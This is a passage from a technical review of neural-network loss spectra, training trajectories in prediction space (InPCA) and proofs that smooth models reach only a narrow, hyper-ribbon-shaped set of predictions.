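Stronger evidence for inheritance comes from the eigenvalues below the outliers. Yang and colleagues trained a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared the spectrum of the pixels with those of the Fisher matrix, the Hessian, the activations (each layer's outputs) and the Jacobian of the logits (the raw scores that the network turns into class probabilities). The network's spectra all drop sharply and then continue in a long tail with a slope similar to that of the data. *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (Mao, 2025), a dissertation that contains this study in full, shows similar plots for a second CIFAR-10 network and for fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

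MNIST is an exception. The spectra of the Hessian and the activations follow the slope of the data, but the slope of the Fisher matrix is quite different. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix nearly coincide at a good fit under squared loss, but classifiers usually minimize *cross-entropy*, the negative log-probability of the correct class. Under this loss, the first of the Hessian's two terms equals the Fisher matrix and has a weight of about p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The second term has a weight of about 1 − p. As p approaches one, both terms shrink at the same rate, so neither has to dominate. In one MNIST network, the predicted probabilities differed from the correct answers by only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ on average, and the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian and the Fisher matrix still overlapped strongly.

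The tail can also be very shallow. One of the MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 600 units and about 0.8 million weights, separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Yang and colleagues counted about 2,400 effective dimensions in it, using a threshold from a generalization bound that a later section derives. Beyond that point the natural logarithm of the eigenvalues falls by about 0.0004 per position, so the eigenvalues fall by a factor of e every 2,545 directions. In the signalling model of the previous section, 48 eigenvalues spanned about six powers of ten, a slope of 0.29. Researchers call both spectra sloppy, although the signalling model's eigenvalues fall more than 700 times faster per direction.

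Yang and colleagues define the decay rate behind this slope as that of the steepest exponential that starts at the threshold and stays above every later eigenvalue. Any finite, strictly decreasing list of eigenvalues has a positive decay rate by this definition, even one that follows a power law, so the definition does not test whether the decay is exponential.

The spectrum depends on the labels as well as the inputs. Mao reports that when 20%, 40% or 60% of the MNIST training images had random labels, the Fisher spectrum of the trained network became less sloppy and its largest eigenvalues grew. Bauer and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels. With the true labels, training moved eigenvalues of moderate size into the tail until the tail's density was close to 1/λ, which means its eigenvalues were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With shuffled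 labels, the moderate and large eigenvalues increased in number, while the smallest became fewer.

Bauer and colleagues conclude that even spacing emerges during training, while Mao describes the spectra of a CIFAR-10 network as qualitatively the same from the first epoch (a pass through the training data) to the last. The two findings may concern different eigenvalues. Mao's plots show the first 3,000 eigenvalues, with the initial spectrum scaled up a thousandfold to match the others. Bauer and colleagues' estimate covers up to 15,000 eigenvalues and is most informative about the small ones.

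Even spacing is easier to see in a simpler network from the same study, with 100 linear units that feed back into one another. Bauer and colleagues chose weights at random to set a target response, then computed how quickly performance falls as the weights move away from those values. The eigenvalues for the 100 output weights span more than ten powers of ten and are almost perfectly evenly spaced for one choice of connection strength. Only 100 of the eigenvalues for the 10,000 internal connections are clearly above zero, because the output weights can compensate for most changes to the connections. Those 100 span about five powers of ten.

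### Power-law fits to the leading eigenvalues

Xie and colleagues proposed the rival description, a power law, in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022). They computed roughly the 1,000 largest Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks and found that these fall close to a straight line on log-log axes, with an exponent near 1. About ten outliers lie off the line, as expected from the class structure.

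They checked the fits with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. For each value of λ, the test compares the fraction of measured eigenvalues below λ with the fraction that the fitted law predicts, and it records the largest gap. The power law passes if the gap is below a critical value, which at the usual 5% level is about 1.36/√n for n eigenvalues. (The text of the paper gives the rule the wrong way round, but its results apply it correctly.) The outcome depended on the network:

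| Network | Does the power law pass? |
|---|---|
| Trained, with ample parameters | yes |
| Untrained, with random weights | no |
| Trained, with too few parameters | no |
| Trained with very large batches (many examples per update) | no |
| Trained on noisy labels | no |

The failures agree with Bauer and colleagues' observation that training and meaningful labels shape the spectrum. The passes are less informative than they look. With 1,000 eigenvalues the critical gap is about 0.043, but for ResNet18, a larger image classifier, Xie and colleagues had only 50 eigenvalues, which raises it to about 0.19. Many smooth curves would pass such a test. The critical value also assumes independent data points and a law fixed in advance, but eigenvalues of one matrix are not independent, and fitting the exponent to the same eigenvalues makes a pass easier.

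A power law with exponent 1 in the sorted eigenvalues corresponds to a density of 1/λ². Bauer and colleagues found a density of 1/λ, which corresponds to exponential decay. The two results would contradict each other if they described the same eigenvalues.

### Language models and longer spectra

The fits of 2022 came from small image classifiers. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, reported power laws in both convolutional networks and language models. The power-law structure of a language model's Hessian also predicted how well the model would generalize during training. Measures based on sharpness, the size of the curvature at the fit, often work for image classifiers but were nearly useless for language models. These fits again cover only the top of the spectrum, a fixed number of leading eigenvalues above a positive cut-off, and the models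 had fewer than a billion parameters (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, 2026).

*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) contains the most extensive measurement of a tail, for both the Hessian and the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, which is the first term of the Hessian and equals the Fisher matrix for cross-entropy loss. The fitted exponent in the tail is about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. Between positions 100,000 and 10 million, the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues follow the same curve for every batch size, up to a constant factor. This part of the curve did not change when the matrix was rescaled as in Adam, an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. The spectra also changed little over the second half of training.

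An exponential cannot fit this tail. An exponential with the same slope at position 100,000 would have a decay rate of about 10⁻⁵, so by position 10 million it would have fallen by a factor of e⁹⁵, or about 10⁴¹. The power law falls by a factor of 83 over the same range, and no plausible measurement error could hide a difference that large. Because of the gap between 0.96 and 0.65, the Hessian and the Fisher matrix should also not be treated as interchangeable in the tail, however well they agree near the top.

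*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits a power law to the covariance eigenvalues of activations in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The exponent is about 1.1 to 1.3 for the LLaMA models, close to the exponents for CIFAR-10 pixels. With 3,072 directions and an exponent of 1.2, the first tenth of the directions would hold about 87% of the variance. Variance depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, so a good match to the variance is only weak evidence about the tail. These exponents are therefore compatible with the evenly spaced tail that Mao and colleagues found for BERT embeddings.

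*Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) studies single layers, 89 in all, from networks trained on three data sets. It relates the curvature of the loss to the gradient, arranged as a matrix with the shape of the layer's weights. The *singular values* σₖ of this matrix measure its strength along pairs of input and output directions, and the curvature along the k-th pair is proportional to σₖ^α for some exponent α. If the singular values fall as k^(−γ), the curvature must therefore fall as k^(−αγ). This helps in estimating the Hessian's spectrum, because gradients take much less computation than Hessians. But the relation can't be used to tell a power law from exponential decay, because exponentially falling singular values would give exponentially falling curvature.

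The spectra of the largest networks are still the least well measured. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectra of open-source language models with up to 100 billion parameters. No computer can store a Hessian of that size, so they used the Lanczos method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. They approximated each product by shifting the weights slightly along the vector in both directions and taking the difference between the two gradients. After m products, the method gives an m-by-m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the spectrum, most accurately at its two ends. For the largest model they computed ten products, which is enough to show the outer edges of the spectrum, including large negative eigenvalues, but not how the billions of eigenvalues in between decay.

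Negative eigenvalues, which mark directions in which the loss curves downwards, also complicate the comparison because they have no real logarithm. Some plots therefore show absolute values, as Mao's do for the Hessian during training. The Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices have no negative eigenvalues.

### How far the two laws conflict

Some of the disagreement is about wording. Yang and colleagues describe small eigenvalues as uniformly distributed over an "exponentially large range", which other authors shorten to exponential decay. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) plots the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues of a trained network on log-log axes and takes the plot as confirmation of exponential decay, but a straight line on those axes indicates a power law.

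Plotting a spectrum with only the vertical axis logarithmic can also make a power law look exponential. A power law with exponent 1 falls tenfold over the first ten positions, halves between positions 1,000 and 2,000, and falls by a third between 2,000 and 3,000. If the vertical axis covers ten powers of ten, as in Mao's plot for CIFAR-10, the last two drops differ by about 1% of the axis height. The curve would look like a sharp initial drop followed by a straight tail, which is how Yang and colleagues describe a sloppy spectrum.

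The MNIST slope shows how close the two laws can be. At position i, a power law with exponent α has a slope of α/i on a semi-logarithmic plot. With an exponent of 1, the slope at position 2,429, where the tail of the MNIST network begins, is 0.0004, the value that Yang and colleagues report. The laws part only further down the list:

| Position | Exponential, falling by a factor of e every 2,545 positions | Power law, exponent 1 |
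|---|---|---|
| 2,429 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.24 |
| 20,000 | 0.0010 | 0.12 |

Yang and colleagues plot this spectrum to about position 20,000 and draw a straight line along its tail, which favours the exponential there. But they compute the spectrum from an approximation of the Hessian that ignores interactions between layers and treats each layer's block as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients coming back to it. Mao compared this approximation with the exact Hessian of an MNIST network and found that the first 2,000 eigenvalues agreed well but the eigenvectors did not. Granziol and Juarev found that leaving out the interactions between layers can produce errors as large as the Hessian itself, even in language models of moderate size.

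The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are all the products of one eigenvalue from each factor. Suppose the eigenvalues of both factors decay exactly exponentially at rate c. The product of the i-th and j-th eigenvalues is then proportional to exp(−c(i + j)), and about s²/2 pairs have i + j below s. The k-th largest product therefore has i + j of about √(2k) and is proportional to exp(−c√(2k)). Mao derives a bound of the same form. This curve is not straight on a semi-log or a log-log plot. It eventually falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power law, so data with an exactly exponential spectrum need not produce a Hessian with an exponential spectrum.

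A single spectrum can also follow a power law among its leading eigenvalues and an exponential among its small ones. The theory of data poisoning mentioned above assumes an eigenvalue density with two regimes. Above a certain scale, it is the density of a power-law spectrum. Below that scale, it is proportional to λ^(a−1), where a is a positive constant. When a is close to zero, this is nearly 1/λ, which corresponds to the even logarithmic spacing that Bauer and colleagues observed.

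The position of the change may depend on the size of the network and its training set. The Fisher matrix of a classifier cannot have more nonzero eigenvalues than the number of training images times the number of classes. The spectrum must fall steeply near that limit, and on a semi-logarithmic plot a steep fall can resemble an exponential tail. The networks of Yang and colleagues and of Bauer and colleagues have fewer than a million weights each, so their spectra end before position one million. In the 2026 measurement that reached position 10 million, the spectrum was much longer, and the power law held over a hundredfold range of positions.

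For trained networks, the evidence favours a power law for the leading eigenvalues below the class outliers, and for the one tail that researchers have followed for millions of positions. The evidence for an exponential is strongest in the far tail of image data and the small eigenvalues of small networks. A stricter comparison would run a held-out test on networks, as Karimian, Mohades and Lederer did on image patches.

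How much the small eigenvalues contribute to the sum of all eigenvalues depends strongly on which law holds. If the power law with exponent 0.96 held from the first position to the ten-millionth, the eigenvalues beyond position 100,000 would make up about a third of the sum. Under an exponential with the slope of the MNIST network, their share would be about 10⁻¹⁷.

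## Measured predictions of thousands of networks during training

The spectra in the previous section describe small steps around one set of weights. Training moves a network much further, and the eigenvalues at the end of a run do not show which predictions the network made along the way. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues recorded those predictions for thousands of networks in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023, published in PNAS in 2024). They found that networks of very different design pass through nearly the same low-dimensional set of predictions.

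### Turning a network into a point

The study used six network architectures, all trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Four are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image. The other two are a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about how the pixels are arranged, and a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to combine.

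| Network | Weights (millions) | Median error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet (convolutional) | 0.3 | 17.6% |
| AllCNN (convolutional) | 0.4 | 15.4% |
| ConvMixer (convolutional) | 0.6 | 11.7% |
| Fully connected | 3.8 | 39.7% |
| ViT | 9.5 | 32.7% |
| Large ResNet (convolutional) | 43.9 | 9.6% |

Mao and colleagues also varied the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates), the batch size, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, the use of cropped and mirrored images, and the random starting weights. They started 3,120 runs and left out the 824 that failed, mainly because of numerical errors, so the results describe training that went reasonably well. They saved the network from each of the remaining 2,296 configurations about 70 times during training, more often near the start, which gave 151,407 models.

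A saved model gives each image ten probabilities, one for each class. The ten sum to one, so nine are free, and 50,000 images give 450,000 free numbers. These numbers are the model's position in prediction space. A network with 0.3 million weights and one with 44 million are points in the same space, even though their weights can't be compared directly. Two reference points are *ignorance*, which gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image, and *truth*, which gives the correct class a probability of one. Standard random starting weights put a network close to ignorance.

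The study measures the gap between two models by the *Bhattacharyya distance*. The models' overlap on an image is the sum over classes of the square root of the product of their probabilities. It is 1 if the models agree exactly and 0 if no class has a positive probability under both. The distance is minus the natural logarithm of the overlap, averaged over the images. The overlap between ignorance and truth is √0.1 on every image, so the distance between them is 1.15. The distance from any model to truth is half its cross-entropy loss.

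The logarithm matters because overlaps multiply across images. Two models with an overlap of 0.99 on each image have a joint overlap of 0.99^50,000, or about 10⁻²¹⁸. Without the logarithm, almost every pair of models would appear completely different.

### Intensive PCA

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which a cloud of points varies most, and it needs only the squared distances between the points. Subtracting the row and column averages from the table of squared distances, adding back the overall average and multiplying by −½ gives a matrix W. The eigenvectors of W give the coordinates of the points, and its eigenvalues measure how much the points vary along each axis. *Intensive PCA*, or InPCA, uses Bhattacharyya distances instead of squared distances.

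Bhattacharyya distances do not always fit into Euclidean space. For example, suppose three models classify an image as "cat" or "dog". Model A gives "cat" 99%, model B gives "dog" 99%, and model U gives each 50%. The distance between A and B is 1.61, and U is 0.26 from both. If these are squared lengths, the lengths are 1.27 and 0.51, so the path from A to B through U (1.01) would be shorter than the straight line between them, which is impossible in Euclidean space. InPCA places A and B 1.27 apart on one axis with U midway between them, then moves U by 0.38 along a second axis on which squared differences count as negative. The squared length from A to U is then 0.635² − 0.38² = 0.26, as required.

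Axes of this kind belong to negative eigenvalues of W, and the second most important axis for the CIFAR-10 training images is one of them. Distances in the plots can therefore be misleading. Truth appears more than four units away from well-trained models whose actual distance from it is below 0.2.

The *explained stress* is the share of the distances that a low-dimensional picture preserves. It equals one minus the square root of the ratio of the sum of squared eigenvalues over the omitted axes to the same sum over all axes. At an explained stress of 76%, the omitted axes hold 0.24², or about 6%, of the total sum of squares.

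| Predictions on | Free numbers per model | Three dimensions | Fifty dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, 50,000 training images | about 50 million | 84% | 96% |

ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet figures come from only 13 training runs, each saved 61 times, so they are weaker evidence that the predictions of many networks lie in a common set.

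In every case the eigenvalues of W spread over a large range, which is why Mao and colleagues call the training manifold a hyper-ribbon. *Geometrical structure of Neural Networks*, a 2014 conference abstract by Hayden, Alemi and Sethna, had already made a similar claim about a stacked autoencoder and a deep belief network trained on MNIST digits. Shortest paths along the model manifold, and slices through it, showed a hierarchy of widths. The abstract gives no numbers, and it concerns the whole model manifold, not the training manifold.

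### Routes, speed and strays

Networks learn at different speeds, so comparing them after equal numbers of updates would mix differences in speed with differences in the path they take. Mao and colleagues instead compared models at equal *progress*. To measure a model's progress, they used the *geodesic*, the shortest path from ignorance (equal probability for every class) to truth (the correct labels). Progress is the position, from 0 to 1, of the point on this path nearest to the model. The distance between two runs is the average distance between their models at equal progress.

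By this measure, architecture accounts for most of the differences between runs, followed by the optimizer and the batch size. Convolutional networks form one cluster, and the fully connected network and the ViT form another. Weight decay and data augmentation make little difference to predictions on the training images. On the test images, the architectures separate more clearly, and the paths of the fully connected network and the ViT each split into two groups depending on whether training used augmentation.

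Runs that differ only in their starting weights stay within a tube around their average, at a median distance of about 0.05 from it. The distance between ignorance and truth is 1.15. InPCA treats distances as squared lengths, so the tube's radius is √0.05/√1.15, or about a fifth, of the length between ignorance and truth, which is narrow but not negligible.

The Large ResNet has almost 150 times as many weights as the Small ResNet, but the two follow similar paths, and the larger network gets further in the same number of updates. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, which have 25.6 and 11.6 million weights, differ in the same way on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues suggest that better training might therefore let small networks match the test error of large ones, but they did not test this.

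Some models stray from the common route. About 1,500 of them, or 1% of the total, have an error of 90%, no better than guessing, but lie away from ignorance. They come from 370 different runs. Models at a distance of more than 2 from truth have a cross-entropy loss above 4, against 2.3 for uniform guessing, so they are confidently wrong. Most of the models that stray early were trained with large batches and plain or accelerated gradient descent, and most of those that stray late were trained with the Adam optimizer. More than half of the networks that strayed from the manifold with a high error still eventually fitted all the training images.

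Mao and colleagues tested whether a different starting point leads to a different route. They trained AllCNN networks on randomly labelled images, using three sets of random labels and ten sets of starting weights, and then continued with the correct labels. The shortest path from the random labels to truth stays at least about 0.83 from ignorance, but the networks came back to distances of 0.1 to 0.5 from it. Within about three epochs, most were less than 0.15 from networks that had started near ignorance. They joined the usual route at various points, so they did not all forget the wrong labels before learning the right ones. On the test images, however, they left the route again later and finished with a higher error.

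### Random walks and shared endpoints

PCA can find a few dominant dimensions even in pure noise. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses a walk in which every step goes in a new random direction. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two positions then depends only on the number of steps between them, so the walk has the same PCA whatever directions it took. Its position along the k-th component is a cosine wave in time, and that component holds 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which gives 61% for the first component and 83% for the first three together.

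The explained stress of such a walk is even higher, because the measure squares the eigenvalues. One dimension explains 72% of the stress and three explain 92%, compared with 76% for the CIFAR-10 networks. A high explained stress for a single training run is therefore not evidence of special structure.

The result for thousands of runs together is harder to dismiss, because 2,296 independent random walks from the same point would each need their own axes, and three dimensions would explain well under 1% of the stress. The networks share leading axes only in their predictions. For runs that differ only in their starting weights, Mao and colleagues found that the share of the variance of the weights in the top few components falls in inverse proportion to the number of runs, as it would for unrelated walks.

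The paths share a start and, when training succeeds, an end, which gives them a common direction whatever happens in between. A common direction greatly raises explained stress. Suppose that 2,296 paths all move steadily from ignorance to truth, and that each also wanders at random in its own directions before returning to the line at the end, with the shared motion and the wandering having equal variance. The shared motion adds up in one eigenvalue, while the wandering is spread over thousands of small ones, and explained stress uses the squares of the eigenvalues, which widens the gap. One dimension would then explain about 99% of the stress while holding only half the variance.

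Ordinary PCA of the probabilities is a useful check because it does not square the eigenvalues. Three dimensions capture 91% of the variance on the training images and 86% on the test images. But PCA is not very sensitive to the small differences between models that are all nearly certain of the right answer, so it is less informative about late training. By another measure, which sums the absolute errors in the distances between models, ten dimensions preserve only 56% of those distances on the test images, for a subset of the networks.

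The geodesic was meant as a control for the training method. Gradient descent did not produce it, and it lies far from all the training paths, but the leading dimensions still capture most of it. Mao and colleagues infer that gradient-based training is not the direct cause of the low dimension. But the control does not rule out shared endpoints as the cause. At every point of the geodesic, the square roots of the probabilities are a weighted sum of their values at ignorance and at truth, so the geodesic lies in a plane by construction.

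Mao and colleagues built a three-dimensional embedding from four points: ignorance, truth, and the averages of models at a progress of about 0.2 and 0.8. For all the models within a distance of 2 from truth, it preserved distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original embedding. The paths therefore share a way of leaving ignorance and a way of approaching truth, as well as a start and an end.

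Mao and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. Along the geodesic, all images improve at the same rate, so the endpoints alone do not explain why the networks depart from it in the same way. The random-label experiment supports this because the networks still joined the usual route after their starting point was changed, although the experiment did not change the endpoint. In their 2025 study of linear models, Mao and colleagues trace the low dimension to the task itself.

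The variation between networks is not always low-dimensional. In a test on synthetic data, the networks' training paths lay in a few dimensions, but 200 models taken from different runs at the same early point in training did not.

### Sensitivity to the starting point

In other experiments, training paths diverge easily. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step and copied it. They changed the copy slightly and continued training both networks on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send the two networks to different minima with a *loss barrier* between them, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights.

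The same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove the barrier, so the networks probably differed by more than the order of their neurons. Averaging the outputs of the two networks raised test accuracy more when their internal representations differed more.

Kwok and colleagues compared weights, barriers and internal representations, but not how the predictions changed during training. Two copies that differ in one weight start much closer together than two networks with independent random weights, and Mao and colleagues found that even networks with independent starts make similar predictions throughout training. Networks can therefore end up in separate minima and still give nearly the same probabilities for the training images. The gain from averaging shows that the remaining differences matter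 on new images.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, studied a network with about 50,000 weights, trained on MNIST using the whole data set for every update. They changed the starting weights by at most 10⁻⁸. At some learning rates, the gap between the original and altered networks first grew exponentially, which is the mark of chaos. They then reduced each training path to one number per epoch, using a method like InPCA but with ordinary distances between weights. The gap still grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, so a path can be unpredictable even when a single coordinate describes it well.

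Kwok and colleagues saw no exponential growth in either the distance between weights or the barriers. They used small batches and a standard learning-rate schedule, whereas the chaos on MNIST appears at unusually large learning rates, so the two findings probably describe different regimes.

*Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports that small transformers trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) quickly settle into three or four dimensions of their weight space, whose orientation varies from run to run. Independent random walks would also each look low-dimensional and point in different directions, so the number of dimensions alone is not enough to distinguish training from a random walk.

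### Language models

The closest counterpart of the PNAS study for language models is *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025). It represents each model by the log-probabilities the model gives to 10,000 texts, after subtracting the average for each model and each text. In these coordinates, the squared distance between two models is proportional to their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how poorly one model's probabilities approximate the other's. The study follows Pythia models of five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training.

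When Kishino and colleagues applied PCA to all five model sizes together, the leading components took similar values for every size, so the paths overlapped. The lower components separated the sizes and looked more like noise. The coordinates leave out each model's average log-probability, so the overlap is not simply a result of the loss falling in every run. Mao and colleagues similarly found that networks of different sizes share a route, but Kishino and colleagues do not report how much of the distance between models the leading components explain.

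The final models still differ by the end of training. Runs of the smallest model with different random seeds end about 0.1 bits per byte of text apart, while the smallest and largest models end 1.7 apart. For comparison, the texts contain roughly 0.71 bits of information per byte. Kishino and colleagues left out two of the nine seeds because their loss spiked during training. *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten seeds at each of five sizes, also found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

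Late in training, the weights and the predictions also move very differently. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance the weights travelled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. For the predictions, it grew as the number of steps to the power of about 0.2. Ten times as many steps therefore multiplied the squared distance by about 10 for the weights, but only by about 1.6 for the predictions.

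## Proof that smooth models can reach only a narrow set of predictions

The networks in the previous section stayed within a narrow set of predictions, although they were flexible enough to leave it. Many scientific models are not that flexible. If a model's output varies smoothly with its input and stays within fixed bounds, the predictions it can reach form a hyper-ribbon, regardless of its equations or number of parameters. The proof requires only polynomials and some linear algebra.

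### Polynomials with shrinking coefficients

Let f(x, w) be a model with one input x, such as time, and any number of parameters w. Rescale x to run from −1 to 1, and write f as a power series a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, whose coefficients depend on w. Suppose the series converges up to a *radius of convergence* R greater than 1, and |f| stays below a constant C for every w and every complex x with |x| < R. Cauchy's inequality then gives |aₖ| ≤ C/R^k.

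Stopping the series after n terms leaves an error of at most C·R^(1−n)/(R − 1). For R = 2 and eleven terms, this is about a thousandth of C. A model with hundreds of parameters is then almost exactly a polynomial with eleven coefficients, and the later coefficients can vary only slightly.

The predictions at n inputs are the coefficients multiplied by a *Vandermonde matrix*, whose columns hold the ones, the inputs, their squares, their cubes and so on. Writing each coefficient as b_k/R^k gives all the b_k the same range and divides the column of k-th powers by R^k. The b_k lie inside a ball, and the rescaled matrix maps that ball to an ellipsoid whose axes have half-lengths equal to the ball's radius times the matrix's singular values.

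With R = 2 and inputs −1, 0 and 1, a ball of radius 1 maps to an ellipsoid of predictions with half-lengths 1.76, 0.71 and 0.20. Along the longest axis, all three predictions rise or fall together. Along the next, the first and last move in opposite directions, and along the shortest, the middle one moves opposite to the average of the other two. The ribbon of the two decaying exponentials had the same three directions, with extents of 3.46, 0.67 and 0.17.

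The singular values keep falling when there are more inputs. If we keep the first m columns of the matrix and set the rest to zero, the resulting matrix can move the predictions in at most m independent directions. The entries in the discarded columns are at most R^(−m), R^(−m−1) and so on, so their total size (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most √n·R^(−m)/√(1 − R^(−2)). The (m + 1)-th singular value is the distance from the full matrix to the nearest matrix with at most m such directions, so it can't exceed this bound. The upper limit on each width of the ellipsoid is therefore roughly 1/R of the limit on the one before. The model manifold lies inside this ellipsoid, apart from the small error from stopping the series.

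The singular values would decay even without the division by R^k. Beckermann and Townsend (2016), in *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure*, proved that every real Vandermonde matrix has rapidly decaying singular values. The number of independent directions needed to reproduce one to accuracy ε grows only as log n times log(1/ε). High powers of x have nearly the same shape between 0 and 1 (flat at first, then a steep rise), so each new column is close to a linear combination of the earlier ones.

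Mao and colleagues point out that this mechanism works even when the input is a single number. The input correlation matrix then has only one eigenvalue and cannot be sloppy, so smoothness and uneven data are separate causes of a steep spectrum.

### What better data can reveal

Suppose R = 2 and, for simplicity, the widths are exactly 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. An experiment with an error of 0.01 can detect differences only along directions wider than 0.01. The seventh width is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the eighth is 1/128, or about 0.008, so the experiment can detect differences along seven directions. With an error of 0.001 it can detect them along ten, because the tenth width is 1/512, or about 0.002, and the eleventh is 1/1,024, which is just under 0.001.

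Reducing the measurement error tenfold therefore reveals three more directions. If the experimenter does this by averaging repeated measurements, it takes a hundred times as many. A model with 50 parameters and one with 500 would both appear to have seven parameters before the reduction and ten after it.

### Parameters that compensate for one another

Waterfall and colleagues had already connected sloppiness with Vandermonde matrices in 2006, but their matrix contains powers of the parameters instead of the inputs. Their result explains the eigenvalues at a single point on the manifold, not the manifold's widths.

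The argument assumes a least-squares fit in which the model is correct and exchanging any two parameters changes nothing, as in a sum of exponentials with equal amplitudes. It also assumes that all the parameters lie within a small distance ε of a common value, with the j-th parameter offset from it by εⱼ. Because the parameters are interchangeable, the predictions depend only on the sum of the offsets, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on. The derivative of the sum of k-th powers with respect to the j-th parameter is k·εⱼ^(k−1), so the Jacobian is a product AV, where V is a Vandermonde matrix with rows of ones, offsets, squared offsets and so on. The Hessian is then VᵀAᵀAV.

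Each row of V is smaller than the one above by a factor of about ε, and V appears twice in the Hessian, so the m-th eigenvalue scales as ε^(2(m−1)). Moving along the stiffest direction shifts all the parameters together. Moving along the next one shifts each parameter in proportion to its offset, which changes their spread but not their average.

The two exponentials with rates 1 and 1.2 fit this rule. Their log-rates are 0.18 apart, so ε is 0.091. For continuous observation, the ratio of the smaller eigenvalue to the larger is about ε²/2, which matches the earlier figure of 1 to 240. For rates of 1 and 1.1, the ratio would be about 1 to 880.

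One step of the argument rested on a conjecture about matrices that Waterfall and colleagues could support only with perturbation theory and numerical tests. Quinn, Wilber and colleagues (2019) proved it in *Chebyshev Approximation and the Global Geometry of Model Predictions*. They showed that if S is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, then multiplying its i-th row and column by ε^(i−1) gives a matrix whose (m + 1)-th largest eigenvalue is at most ε^(2m)/(1 − ε²) times the largest entry of S.

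Real models rarely have fully interchangeable parameters, and their eigenvalues are less regularly spaced than the argument predicts. Waterfall and colleagues suspected that such models contain several groups of interchangeable parameters, each with its own regular spectrum. For exponentials with widely spread rates, they reproduced the irregular spacing by overlaying the spectra of several separate fits, each with a narrower range of rates. When they also let the initial amounts in the radioactive mixture vary, the rates and the amounts formed two such groups. The grouping is still a conjecture for the biological models.

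### Interpolation between measured points

In *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009) explained the ribbon more directly by asking how much a model's value at one time can still vary once its values at other times are known.

Exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through n given points. At any other time t, a smooth function f differs from that polynomial by

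(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ) · f⁽ⁿ⁾(ξ)/n!,

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative and ξ is some time in the interval. If f⁽ⁿ⁾/n! never exceeds R^(−n), and the n measured times all lie within δ of t, the difference is at most (δ/R)^n. All parameter settings that agree at the n measured times share the same polynomial, so their predictions at t differ by at most twice that amount. Geometrically, fixing n values cuts a slice through the model manifold, and the slice gets narrower by a factor of about δ/R with each additional value. With δ = 1/2 and R = 2, each measurement leaves a quarter of the previous range.

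Transtrum and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with a sum of infinitely many decaying exponentials, all with positive amplitudes. Suppose the signal is 1 at time 0 and 1/e, or 0.368, at time 1. At time 3/4, it can then be anywhere from 0.368 to 0.472. If the signal at time 1/2 is also fixed at 0.487, the midpoint of its possible range, the signal at time 3/4 must lie between 0.407 and 0.423. This range is six times narrower, although the model still has infinitely many parameters.

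This also explains why densely sampled data are redundant. Measurements much closer together than R nearly determine one another, so a long series of them may contain only a few independent numbers. Transtrum and colleagues expect the pattern not to hold for models in which the data measure each parameter separately, or for chaotic models, whose predictions depend very sensitively on the parameters.

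### Chebyshev polynomials and a sharper bound

A power series around zero is inefficient for this purpose, and the Taylor argument doesn't apply to some smooth functions. For example, 1/(1 + 4x²) is smooth between −1 and 1, but its power series converges only for x between −1/2 and 1/2, because the function becomes infinite at x = i/2.

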